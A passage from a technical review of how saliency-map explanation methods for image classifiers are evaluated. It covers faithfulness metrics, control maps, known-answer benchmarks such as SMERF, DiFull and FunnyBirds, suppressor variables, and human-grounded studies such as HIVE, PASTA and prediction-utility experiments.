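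The metric may have a low alpha because it is erratic, or because different methods really are better on different images, in which case even a perfect metric would have a low alpha. Tomsett and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish these two causes. Images differ from human raters, who are supposed to judge the same thing, because each image poses a new problem. In either case, a method's average rank is a poor guide to the quality of its map for the next image.

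Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether different metrics agree about the same method's maps. The correlation between the single-pixel metric and the metric that removes the most relevant pixels first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient's magnitude. Two versions of the removal metric that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations of just 0.57 to 0.77.

Scores from removing the most relevant pixels first correlated positively with scores from removing the least relevant first, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. If the two metrics agreed, the correlations would be negative, because the paper defines the scores so that a large fall in the network's confidence is good in the first case and bad in the second. The network probably loses confidence quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed, which would raise both scores together.

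The ranking of the methods also nearly reversed between the two removal orders. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, scored best. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this to both methods giving low values to large areas of even colour, which can be painted over without removing much that the network needs. The edge detector could therefore score well without using any information about the network.

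Some disagreement is expected, since the two orders test different pixels. Gevaert and colleagues therefore classify metrics by whether they test the top of a map's ranking, the bottom or all of it, because a map can be right at one end and wrong at the other. They extended the analysis to more metrics and eight datasets, and again found that the metrics seem to measure different things. Results from one dataset also did not necessarily hold for another. The wider range of tests addresses a limit of the earlier study, which used only one network and one dataset and claimed only that metrics *can* be unreliable.

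### Scoring maps that are known to be useless

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three control maps (random noise, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image). They used 2,000 ImageNet images with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

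None of the six metrics meant to measure faithfulness consistently ranked all three controls low. On the ResNet-50 networks, random noise did well on pixel flipping, which deletes pixels, and on selectivity, which deletes patches. The bright spot came first or last, depending on the dataset, on a metric that adds features in order of importance and checks whether the class's probability keeps rising.

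Selectivity shows that a reliable metric can still favour noise. Stassin and colleagues scored the methods with four replacement values, and selectivity was the only faithfulness metric whose rankings stayed similar throughout, with correlations above 0.85. This consistency made it the most reliable of the six metrics in the psychometric sense.

Three other metrics measure whether a map stays stable when the image changes slightly. The bright spot inevitably came first on two of them, because it never changes. The edge detector scored among the best on the third, which is harder to justify, since small disturbances create new edges.

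Two metrics measure how much a map changes under randomisation. One compares the maps before and after scrambling the model's weights, and the other compares the map for the predicted class with the map for a random class. Both ranked the edge detector and the bright spot low, as they should. But noise could score well on both because it changes each time, and on CIFAR-10 it ranked very high on the random-class test. Stassin and colleagues describe this problem themselves, so their later statement that the controls revealed no consistent flaws in these two metrics is too generous.

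The two metrics ranked methods similarly on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.76 for each network. That figure seems to include the controls, which may account for some of the agreement, since the two fixed maps ranked near the bottom on both metrics. The correlation is not a reason to skip the class-sensitivity test, which attention rollout would fail even though it would pass the weight test.

A control can score well even when the metric is sound. A bright spot in the center of the map often covers the object, and removing the middle of a photograph may well remove what the network used, so a faithful metric could reasonably rank the spot above a poor saliency method. Random noise is unrelated to the object's position. If it beats a real method, either the metric is wrong or the method is no better than noise, and deciding which requires other evidence.

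### Does every metric need another metric?

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) turns checks of this kind into a general procedure called MetaQuantus, which puts a metric through two tests. The test for resilience to noise checks that the scores change little under small disturbances, such as noise in the input. The test for reactivity to an adversary checks that they do change when something has gone badly wrong, for example when randomness replaces information.

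A metric should be resilient to slight noise and react when a map is replaced with a random one. A metric that gave every map a score of 0.5 would be perfectly resilient but would never react, while one that returned random numbers would not be resilient. Even a metric with both properties may not measure faithfulness. For example, the overlap between a map and a hand-drawn box around the object would probably change little under slight noise and fall sharply for a random map, but it measures plausibility.

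MetaQuantus also produces scores, so someone could ask for a test of those, and another layer of scores would raise the same question. Its assumptions need defending too. Ju and colleagues showed with synonyms that a small disturbance can change what a network bases its prediction on without changing the prediction. In that case, a good metric's score for an unchanged map should change.

The regress of checking one metric with another stops at facts we can establish without a metric. We know from how an edge detector works that its output contains no information about a network, and a reversed ranking cannot be right if the original was. If a metric scores such a map above one that is certainly better, we can reject the metric without further tests.

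Control maps can show that a metric is faulty but not that it is sound, because a metric might rank every useless control map last and still put the real methods in the wrong order. Testing that order requires a case where we know which real map should rank first, such as a mosaic of labelled photographs.

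## Can a benchmark with a known answer settle the matter?

A known-answer benchmark can prove that a map is wrong, because the benchmark's designer knows which parts of the input could have affected the network's output. Proving that a map is right is harder, because the designer must first decide what "important" means, and that decision can favour some methods over others.

### Pointing at the object

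Early tests of this kind took the answer from people. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls on the object that the class names. A stricter version keeps only the brightest area of the map, *A*, and compares it with the box *B* that someone has drawn around the object. The score is the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The usual pass mark is 0.5. If *A* and *B* are the same size, a map reaches it when at least two thirds of the bright pixels lie inside the box.

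Both versions measure plausibility, because they assume that the network relies on the object. High accuracy does not justify that assumption. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises baseball bats by the hitter and the glove.

### Four photographs in a grid

A mosaic test replaces the hand-drawn box with a whole photograph. The tester arranges four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, asks for the map of one class and measures how much of it falls in that class's cell. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, use a version called the grid pointing game. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive saliency of pixel *p*, the score for cell $x_i$ is:

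$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. A class-agnostic map also averages 0.25, because it is the same for all four classes and its four scores add up to 1. Random noise scores about 0.25 too, although it passes the overlap test for class sensitivity. Another advantage is that each cell includes the background, so if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a map that marks the snow still gets full credit.

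The test works only if each cell contains no evidence for the other cells' classes. Rao and colleagues try to ensure this by using photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, but they show a grid where this precaution fails. Two dogs of different breeds sit in opposite corners, and each raises the score for the other's breed. The network pools evidence from the whole grid, so a faithful map for one breed should mark both dogs, but the test would penalise it for marking the second. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) adds that a grid of photographs may be out of distribution for the network.

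### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues address this by rewiring the network. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own copy of the classifier. The score for the class in the top-left cell then depends only on the top-left photograph, so any saliency elsewhere is an error, even if the photographs share features. Painting the other cells black would not guarantee this. As they explain in a follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a blacked-out patch can still influence the network through its shape and position.

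The same class also appears in the top-left and bottom-right cells. A method that marks anything resembling the class will highlight both cells, although only one can affect the score.

Grad-CAM makes this mistake because it averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose one feature map has an activation of 2 in both of those cells and 0 in the other two, and the gradient of the top-left score is 0.4 in the top-left cell and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all four cells to get a weight of 0.1, then multiplies the whole feature map by it. Both cells get 0.2, so $L_i$ is only 0.5. LayerCAM multiplies gradients and activations position by position, which gives 0.8 and 0, and it also avoids the error in Rao and colleagues' experiments.

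RISE also does badly because its random masks often reveal parts of several cells at once, so it gives irrelevant pixels credit when they are visible alongside relevant ones. Occlusion and the gradient methods place their saliency almost perfectly.

That near-perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, because no gradient can travel along a cut connection. Even guided backpropagation passes, though its maps hardly depend on the class. In the ordinary grid pointing game, where the cells stay connected, the gradient methods' maps at the input layer were almost as likely to put positive saliency outside the right cell as inside it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot be used to evaluate what a map marks within the right cell.

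### How deep does the explanation go?

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, from the final convolutional layer to the class score, while gradient methods usually go all the way back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods to the final convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead had come from an easier task.

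Blurring also closed the gap. Rao and colleagues smoothed the maps that integrated gradients produced at the input layer of a VGG11 network, using a filter 257 pixels wide, and the method then overtook Grad-CAM. Each cell of the mosaic is 224 pixels wide, so the filter averages over an area about as large as a cell. Positive and negative noise within that area cancel before the score discards negative values. This suggests that the unsmoothed map already had its net attribution in the right cell, but it does not support the map's finer detail.

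The follow-up study extended the tests to seven networks and added layer-wise relevance propagation, which performed best overall in the grid pointing game. This seems to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' finding that maps made with its $z^+$ rule barely depend on the class. The likely explanation is that Rao and colleagues used the $z^+$ rule only in the convolutional layers and kept negative contributions in the fully connected ones. The signal could then become class-specific before it reached the $z^+$ layers, where convolutions spread it only to nearby positions.

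The high score also comes partly from a match between method and metric. Rao and colleagues point out that the $z^+$ rule passes back only positive contributions and the grid pointing game counts only positive saliency. When they varied how much extra weight the method gave to positive contributions, its performance changed greatly.

### Counting evidence against a class

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, score the negative values too. Each of their mosaics has two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. Positive saliency on the target photographs counts as a true positive (*tp*) and on the others as a false positive (*fp*). Negative saliency on the other photographs counts as a true negative (*tn*), and on the target photographs as a false negative. The usual measures for classifiers then apply to maps, including:

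$$\text{Precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + fp}, \qquad \text{Specificity} = \frac{tn}{tn + fp}$$

They tested a VGG11 and a ResNet50 on an easy pair of classes (tabby cats and sports cars), a hard pair (Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs) and 10,000 mosaics from all of ImageNet. As they expected, precision was much lower for the dogs than for the cats and cars.

To check reliability, they used Krippendorff's alpha to measure whether the methods ranked in the same order across mosaics. For precision on the ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 for cats and cars and 0.71 on ImageNet, well above the best value of 0.48 in Tomsett and colleagues' removal tests. On the VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different networks, images and methods, so the metrics alone may not explain the gap.

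Most of the other measures were more reliable than precision, but this may be partly due to their formulas. Suppose a method puts 90 units of positive saliency on the target photographs and 10 on the others, and produces no negative values. Its precision is 0.90 and its specificity is 0. B-cos networks, whose layers are altered to make the network inherently interpretable, came close to this, with high precision and a specificity near 0. If a metric ranks a method last on nearly every mosaic because the method produces no negative values, the metric will look reliable whether or not it measures faithfulness.

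Fresz and colleagues recommend layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP for ImageNet, with reservations. No method did well on every measure. The best average specificity on the ResNet50 was below 0.6, while random guessing would give about 0.5.

They also describe a case in which the scores mislead. If all photographs of one class share a background that no other class has, the network may recognise the class by that background. Maps that mark the background fall in the right cells and score highly, but a person looking at them would see that the network is biased. The high score is still correct about faithfulness, since the background really is the evidence. But a map marking the object, which the network ignores, would score just as well, because a mosaic can only show which photograph mattered, not which part of it.

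Fresz and colleagues add that a method could get perfect scores by marking a single pixel. That pixel would still have to be in the right photograph, and a pixel in a fixed position would be right only half the time. The exploit is therefore less serious than Fake-CAM, which needs no information about the image.

### Planting the reasoning

Researchers can test what a map marks within a picture by building pictures that make the network rely on chosen objects. Yang and Kim's 2019 benchmark, BAM, pastes objects from some photographs onto the scenes of others. One network learns to name the object and another to name the scene, so an object should matter more to the network that names objects. This gives a known answer about how the two networks' maps should differ, but not about the correct map for either network.

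Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, SMERF, to get an exact answer for more complicated rules. Its images are black, 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. There are 12 possible combinations. A rule determines each image's label, and they train a convolutional network until it is almost perfectly accurate on new images of every combination.

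Two of the seven rules are simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. In one of them, the small box decides the label when the large box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise:

| Objects in the image | Label | What the map should mark |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, small box | 0 for A, 1 for B | Letter |
| Letter, large box | 0 | Large box |
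| Letter, both boxes | 1 | Both boxes |

Kim and colleagues count a map as successful if more than half of its total saliency falls on the right objects. This threshold is far above chance, since the large box covers only 2.4% of the image.

With the simple rules, most of the ten families of methods passed on average, except for the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the related DeconvNet. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. Adding irrelevant objects to an image drew saliency away from the relevant ones, even though the rule had not changed.

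The complex rules caused far more failures. Across all five, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded for every such combination under any rule, and it did so under just one. With the rule in the table, most methods succeeded when only the small box accompanied the letter, and all of them failed when the large box was present. This pattern would be expected if the maps marked the letter whether or not it counted. Integrated gradients, among the best methods overall, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

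These are serious failures, but the answer key is less certain than it looks. In the second row of the table, the label is 0 partly because the small box is missing, and the key cannot record an absence. High accuracy also shows only that the letter doesn't change the label. The letter could still lower the logit from 10 to 8 without changing the label, and a faithful map of the logit would then give the letter some weight. Small effects like this could explain a little saliency on the wrong object, but they are less likely to explain maps that put most of their saliency there.

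### Removing parts the network has seen missing

FunnyBirds determines how much each part of a bird matters by intervening on the network's input. It consists of 50,500 computer-generated pictures of birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. Hesse and colleagues can render the same bird again without its beak, leaving no hole in the picture, and they include birds with missing parts in the training data. Removing a part therefore doesn't create an out-of-distribution input, and the fall in the logit measures how much the part mattered.

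The correctness score is the rank correlation between these falls and the total saliency on each part, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. A class-sensitivity test picks two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird. Each species' map should give more weight to the parts that species shares with the bird than the other species' map does. Unlike the overlap test, this test requires the map to change in the right direction, so noise generated anew for each map scores about 0.5.

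| Method | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, vision transformer | Class sensitivity, VGG16 | Class sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Class sensitivity, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
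| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.76 | – | – | 0 |

Of these methods, Grad-CAM has the best correctness score on the VGG16, integrated gradients on the ResNet-50, and RISE on the transformer. The best method therefore depends on the network, even when the dataset and the definition of the answer are fixed. Attention rollout is almost as correct as RISE on the transformer, but it scores 0 for class sensitivity because it is class-agnostic.

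The answer key is built by removing one part at a time, which assumes that the network handles each part separately. Hesse and colleagues state this assumption openly, but it need not be true. Occlusion makes the same assumption, so a version of it that used the same renderer would get a perfect score by construction. The key also marks redundant parts as unimportant.

### The same idea on photographs

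Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, apply this approach to ImageNet. They divide each photograph into 16 patches, blank out one at a time, and correlate the drop in the logit with each patch's saliency. To make images with a blank patch familiar to the network, they first train it further on photographs, half of which have one random patch missing. The position of the missing patch is unrelated to the class, so, unlike in ROAR, the network cannot use it to learn the class. They also need only one retrained network for all the methods.

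This training hardly changed the ResNet-50. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its probabilities for the correct class differed from the original network's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. With the most damaging patch removed from each photograph, accuracy rose more, from 41.9% to 54.0%. The table compares ordinary cumulative deletion with the single-patch test before and after the training. Higher is better in every column.

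| Method | Cumulative deletion | Single patch, original network | Single patch, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, noise reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM is clearly ahead before the network learns to handle missing patches, but afterward integrated gradients with a noise reference does slightly better. This supports the suspicion that unfamiliar inputs had been raising Grad-CAM's score.

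The replacement value also mattered much less than in Picard and colleagues' experiments. Hesse and colleagues repeated the training and testing with random and blurred patches, and the resulting rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96. Integrated gradients even did worse with the zero reference, which matched the test's replacement value, than with noise. The replacement value may have mattered less because training included the altered images, or because the test changes less of each image, never more than a sixteenth.

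Two of their conclusions follow partly from how the test defines the correct answer. They find that maps of the logit are more correct than maps of the probability, but the test itself measures drops in the logit. They also find that BagNet, which adds up evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, has by far the best maps, with a score of 0.797. Because BagNet mostly adds up separate patches, removing one subtracts roughly its contribution, so the known answer is nearly exact. A score of 0.25 on an ordinary network could mean that the maps are poor, or that the network combines patches in ways that single removals miss.

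### A feature that cancels noise

A sharper disagreement about the right answer arises even in a linear model with two features. Suppose one microphone records a signal *z*, which is either 1 or −1, together with the hum of a fan, $\eta$. A second microphone records only the hum. The task is to recover *z*:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The second recording has no statistical link with *z*, so a model that used it alone could only guess. But subtracting it removes the noise from the first recording and lets the model predict *z* perfectly. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

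Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, adopt the definition that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By this definition, any map that marks $x_2$ is wrong. They show that the gradient marks $x_2$, and that pixel flipping, the removal test, also marks it when used to measure importance.

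The effect can be large. In their more general model, the two features contain correlated noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of *c*, and the best possible linear classifier has these weights:

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Here $\alpha$ only sets the overall scale. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the only feature that carries information about the class.

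In a single case, the suppressor can even look like the only evidence for the prediction. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = -3$, the recordings are −2 and −3 and the output is 1. Gradient times input assigns −2 to the first recording and 3 to the second. Setting the second to zero changes the output to −2 and reverses the prediction, while setting the first to zero raises the output to 3.

Whether these maps are wrong depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who wants to know what the model used should be told about $x_2$, since the model fails without it, but the same maps would mislead a reader who wants to learn which recordings contain the signal. Similarly, in photographs, a network that judges a banana's ripeness by its colour might use a white wall behind it to correct for the lighting, even though the wall has no connection with ripeness.

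Wilming and colleagues discuss an alternative from Haufe and colleagues (2014) that measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the microphone example, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, as their definition requires. But if the model ignored a third recording that contained *z* without noise, that recording's covariance with the output would also be 1. The measure describes the data well, but it can credit a feature the model never used.

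The suppressor argument is therefore a good objection to reading a map as an account of the world, but not to reading it as an account of the model. It also means that two benchmarks with known answers can grade the same map in opposite ways. A benchmark that takes its answer from statistical association would penalise a map for marking $x_2$, while one that takes its answer from interventions, as FunnyBirds does, would penalise a map for omitting $x_2$.

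### Do the results carry over to ordinary networks?

The most direct evidence comes from Hesse and colleagues, who scored 19 methods on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet. The two rankings, computed from the published scores, have a correlation of about 0.67. Integrated gradients did well on both, but RISE was second on the birds and seventh on the photographs. The best reference for integrated gradients also changed, from zero to noise. This moderate agreement shows that the ranking carries over fairly well from drawings to photographs, but it doesn't show that the definition of importance is right, because both tests use the same one.

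Kim and colleagues found the same drop from simple to complex rules with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst cases became worse, and every method fell far short of the pass mark even with simple rules. They suggest that SMERF gives a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in practice. This is plausible and fits Hesse and colleagues' finding that scores fall as networks get deeper. But the limit is not guaranteed to hold, because a network trained on real photographs may follow a simpler rule than the ones Kim and colleagues planted.

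A failure in DiFull carries over to an ordinary network only if its cause is present there too. Grad-CAM's error in DiFull came from averaging gradients that differed between positions. An ordinary ResNet averages each final feature map over the whole image and then applies a linear layer, so the gradient of a logit is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing. Grad-CAM's map at that layer, before the ReLU, therefore breaks down the logit exactly, apart from a constant term and the overall scale. The original VGG networks have fully connected layers that treat positions differently, so the error could occur in them without any rewiring.

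## What can tests with people show?

A faithful map is of little use if nobody can understand it. Human-grounded metrics therefore score maps by people's judgements, annotations or performance on a task. These metrics can show whether a map helps people, but people may like, or even benefit from, a map that has little to do with the network.

### Rating, matching and using a map

In the simplest design, people rate a map, for example for how clear or trustworthy it looks. In another, researchers compare the map with marks that people made without seeing it. The pointing game does this with boxes around objects, and Ju and colleagues note that many text studies do it with the sentiment tags that annotators gave to single words. In the most demanding design, people use the map to do a task, such as guessing the model's output or spotting its errors, and researchers measure how well they do.

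Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work with the explanations. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as a deletion score, instead of people.

### Naming the class from the map

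To test class-specificity, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing objects of two classes, made a map for one class, and asked 43 online workers which class it showed. Guessing would give 50%. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation.

Guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the class, so a score near chance is expected, and the improvement must come from the Grad-CAM part of Guided Grad-CAM. But people can name the class from any picture that isolates the right object. A program that cut out the object along a hand-drawn outline would score close to 100% without using the network.

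Selvaraju and colleagues also report that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both made the same predictions. The cut-out program could not help them do this, because it would produce the same picture for both networks.

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, made the choice harder. They showed people a photograph of an animal with maps for the four classes that a VGG-16 rated highest, and asked which map belonged to the true class. Each survey had 20 to 25 respondents, who knew some machine learning but had no experience of explanation methods. Respondents chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 35.8% with contrastive excitation backpropagation and 31.7% with the gradient. FullGrad (23.7%) and integrated gradients (22.2%) did no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

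In another survey, people rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the maps for several photographs of the same bird species highlighted the same parts. FullGrad scored highest, at 4.51, and Grad-CAM lowest, at 3.22. These results do not contradict those of the first survey, because the two surveys asked different questions about different pictures. But using consistency ratings alone would have led to recommending FullGrad, even though people could not tell which of its maps belonged to the true class.

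### Choosing among four unlabelled maps

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In their main task, workers saw a photograph and the maps for four classes, without the class names. They chose the map that they thought belonged to the correct class and, in a second question, the one for the class the model had predicted. Chance is 25% for both. These are the percentages of right answers for Grad-CAM and BagNet:

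| Question | Model's prediction | Grad-CAM, birds | BagNet, birds | Grad-CAM, ImageNet | BagNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | Right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 | 38.4 |
| Which class is correct? | Wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| Which class did the model predict? | Right | 69.2 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| Which class did the model predict? | Wrong | 53.6 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 34.0 |

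The second question is the better test of the maps. When the model is wrong, a faithful map shows what led to the wrong prediction and need not reveal the right answer, so the low scores in the second row are not evidence that the maps are unfaithful. With Grad-CAM maps of bird images, workers identified the model's wrong prediction 53.6% of the time, about twice the 25% chance rate. Random noise passes the overlap test but would not help workers beat chance on this question.

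However, a poor result does not show that the maps are wrong. BagNet predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so the maps fully determine its prediction. Workers only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue, but they chose correctly at most half the time. Kim, Meister and colleagues infer that BagNet's maps for the leading classes look alike to people.

In a separate task, workers saw one prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones on birds, and 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones on ImageNet. With BagNet's maps, they accepted 57.6% of the wrong predictions on birds and 64.4% on ImageNet.

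Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias. No group judged the predictions without maps, so the study cannot show how much of this trust the maps caused. It does show that the maps gave people little help in catching errors. A convincing map for a wrong prediction may still be faithful, since a network can base its prediction on the right part of a bird and still get the species wrong.

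### A score that imitates raters

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 633,000 ratings for the PASTA benchmark. It covers 1,000 images from four datasets, seven classifiers and 20 explanation methods, 14 of which produce saliency maps. Each explanation received five ratings on each of six questions, from a pool of 24 annotators. The first question was whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the predicted class. Others were whether it was trustworthy, whether it was easy to understand and how much it changed when the image was disturbed.

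They then trained a network to predict the ratings. A pretrained model that handles both images and text converts the photograph, with the map laid over it, into a list of numbers. A small network takes these numbers and the class label and produces the PASTA-score.

On new images and unfamiliar methods, the best version's answers to the first question had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating. A single annotator's correlation was 0.84, but that annotator's own vote had helped decide the most common rating. For ratings of ease of understanding, the best correlation was only 0.25.

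Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the PASTA-score with an earlier benchmark that imitates human-drawn maps, and describe the rankings as consistent. Guided backpropagation is last in both, but the top method differs. RISE is well ahead of Grad-CAM on the earlier benchmark, while Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on the PASTA-score, at 3.15 against 3.11.

The PASTA-score's input contains no information about how the classifier reached its prediction. If a method drew the same map for two classifiers that relied on different parts of a photograph, the map would get the same score for both, although it could be faithful to at most one.

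To test how the score relates to faithfulness, Kazmierczak and colleagues used it to choose the best-looking map for each image on a ResNet50. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between pixels' saliency and the change in the model's output when those pixels are removed. The average correlation was 0.0627 for the chosen maps and 0.0579 across all methods. They conclude that explanations can be made more interpretable without becoming less faithful. But both values are close to zero, and one would expect a similar result if people's preferences were unrelated to faithfulness. FullGrad supplied nearly half of the chosen maps, although Samuel and colleagues' respondents could not pick out its map for the true class.

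Another experiment shows what happens when a method aims only to please. Kazmierczak and colleagues mixed the PASTA-score into the class probability that RISE uses to weight its masks:

$$w = \lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{prob}}$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the classifier's probability drops out of the formula. The resulting maps marked areas that the ordinary RISE maps did not and left out others. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such maps do not account for the model's true behaviour and may not be useful.

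### Raters who expect the object

Raters who expect a classifier to use the dog in an image will prefer a map that marks the dog to one that marks the snow behind it, regardless of which the classifier used. Their rating is a circular metric because it rewards the map that fits their assumption about what matters.

*AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias and notes that the opposite mistake is also possible. If the network did use the object but the map marked something else, a viewer might not realise that the map was wrong.

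PASTA's first question encourages this bias because it asks annotators to compare the map with their own explanation. However, people do not simply want an outline of the object. The maps that Kazmierczak and colleagues optimised for the score tended to be large but did not consistently cover the whole object.

A survey by Stefanowski (2026), reported in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, gives more direct evidence that expectations shape people's choices. In it, 148 people chose the best explanations for pictures of well-known animals and named the body parts that mattered most for recognising each animal. The explanations came from RISE, ACE (which looks for recurring visual concepts) and ProtoPNet (a network that compares parts of an image with examples from its training data).

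ProtoPNet received the most points overall, with 1,045, compared with 763 for ACE and 643 for RISE. People's choices correlated with the features they had said they expected. For example, support for ProtoPNet was associated with expecting stripes on tigers and zebras, and support for ACE with expecting an elephant's trunk. The networks may have used the stripes, but the survey could not show whether they did.

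### Learning to predict the network

The best reply to this objection is to give people a task with a right answer, since liking a map does not help them do it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 online workers learn to predict a classifier's output. Each worker saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its output on seven new images without maps, and repeated the whole procedure twice with fresh images.

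Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could give away the label, for example by putting a spot on the left for "husky" and on the right for "wolf". People would then predict the output perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier worked.

If $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who has seen *K* examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}$ one who has seen the same examples without maps, the usefulness of a method is:

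$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The overall score combines the three rounds.

In one scenario, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Half the predictions shown were wrong, so someone who simply named the animal would score 50%. In another, a classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which most people cannot do. The last used two kinds of fox that an ImageNet classifier often confused. A control group saw maps from a model of what catches the human eye, which made no use of the classifier. An asterisk marks a score significantly better than having no map:

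| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky scenario shows how a task can penalise a map that is merely plausible. A map that always marked the animal would direct people to ears and muzzles, which did not decide the output. Grad-CAM helped participants notice the background instead. In the first round, they correctly predicted 77.6% of the outputs, compared with 55.7% for people without maps.

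The best method changed with the task. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit a large feature such as the background, while the gradient's fine detail suits the veins and edges of a leaf. They also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) repeats this conclusion. The evidence is weak, because the control was slightly better than no map on leaves and only slightly worse in the other two scenarios.

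No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues propose that a map shows which parts of the image mattered to the network, but not which features of those parts. If an ear is highlighted, the viewer can't tell whether its shape, width or colour mattered. As evidence, they measured how similar the highlighted patches of the two classes looked, and found high similarity for the foxes, from 0.378 to 0.410 depending on the method. But integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on leaves and still helped people there, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation. The fox result also comes from a single pair of classes, chosen because the network confused them.

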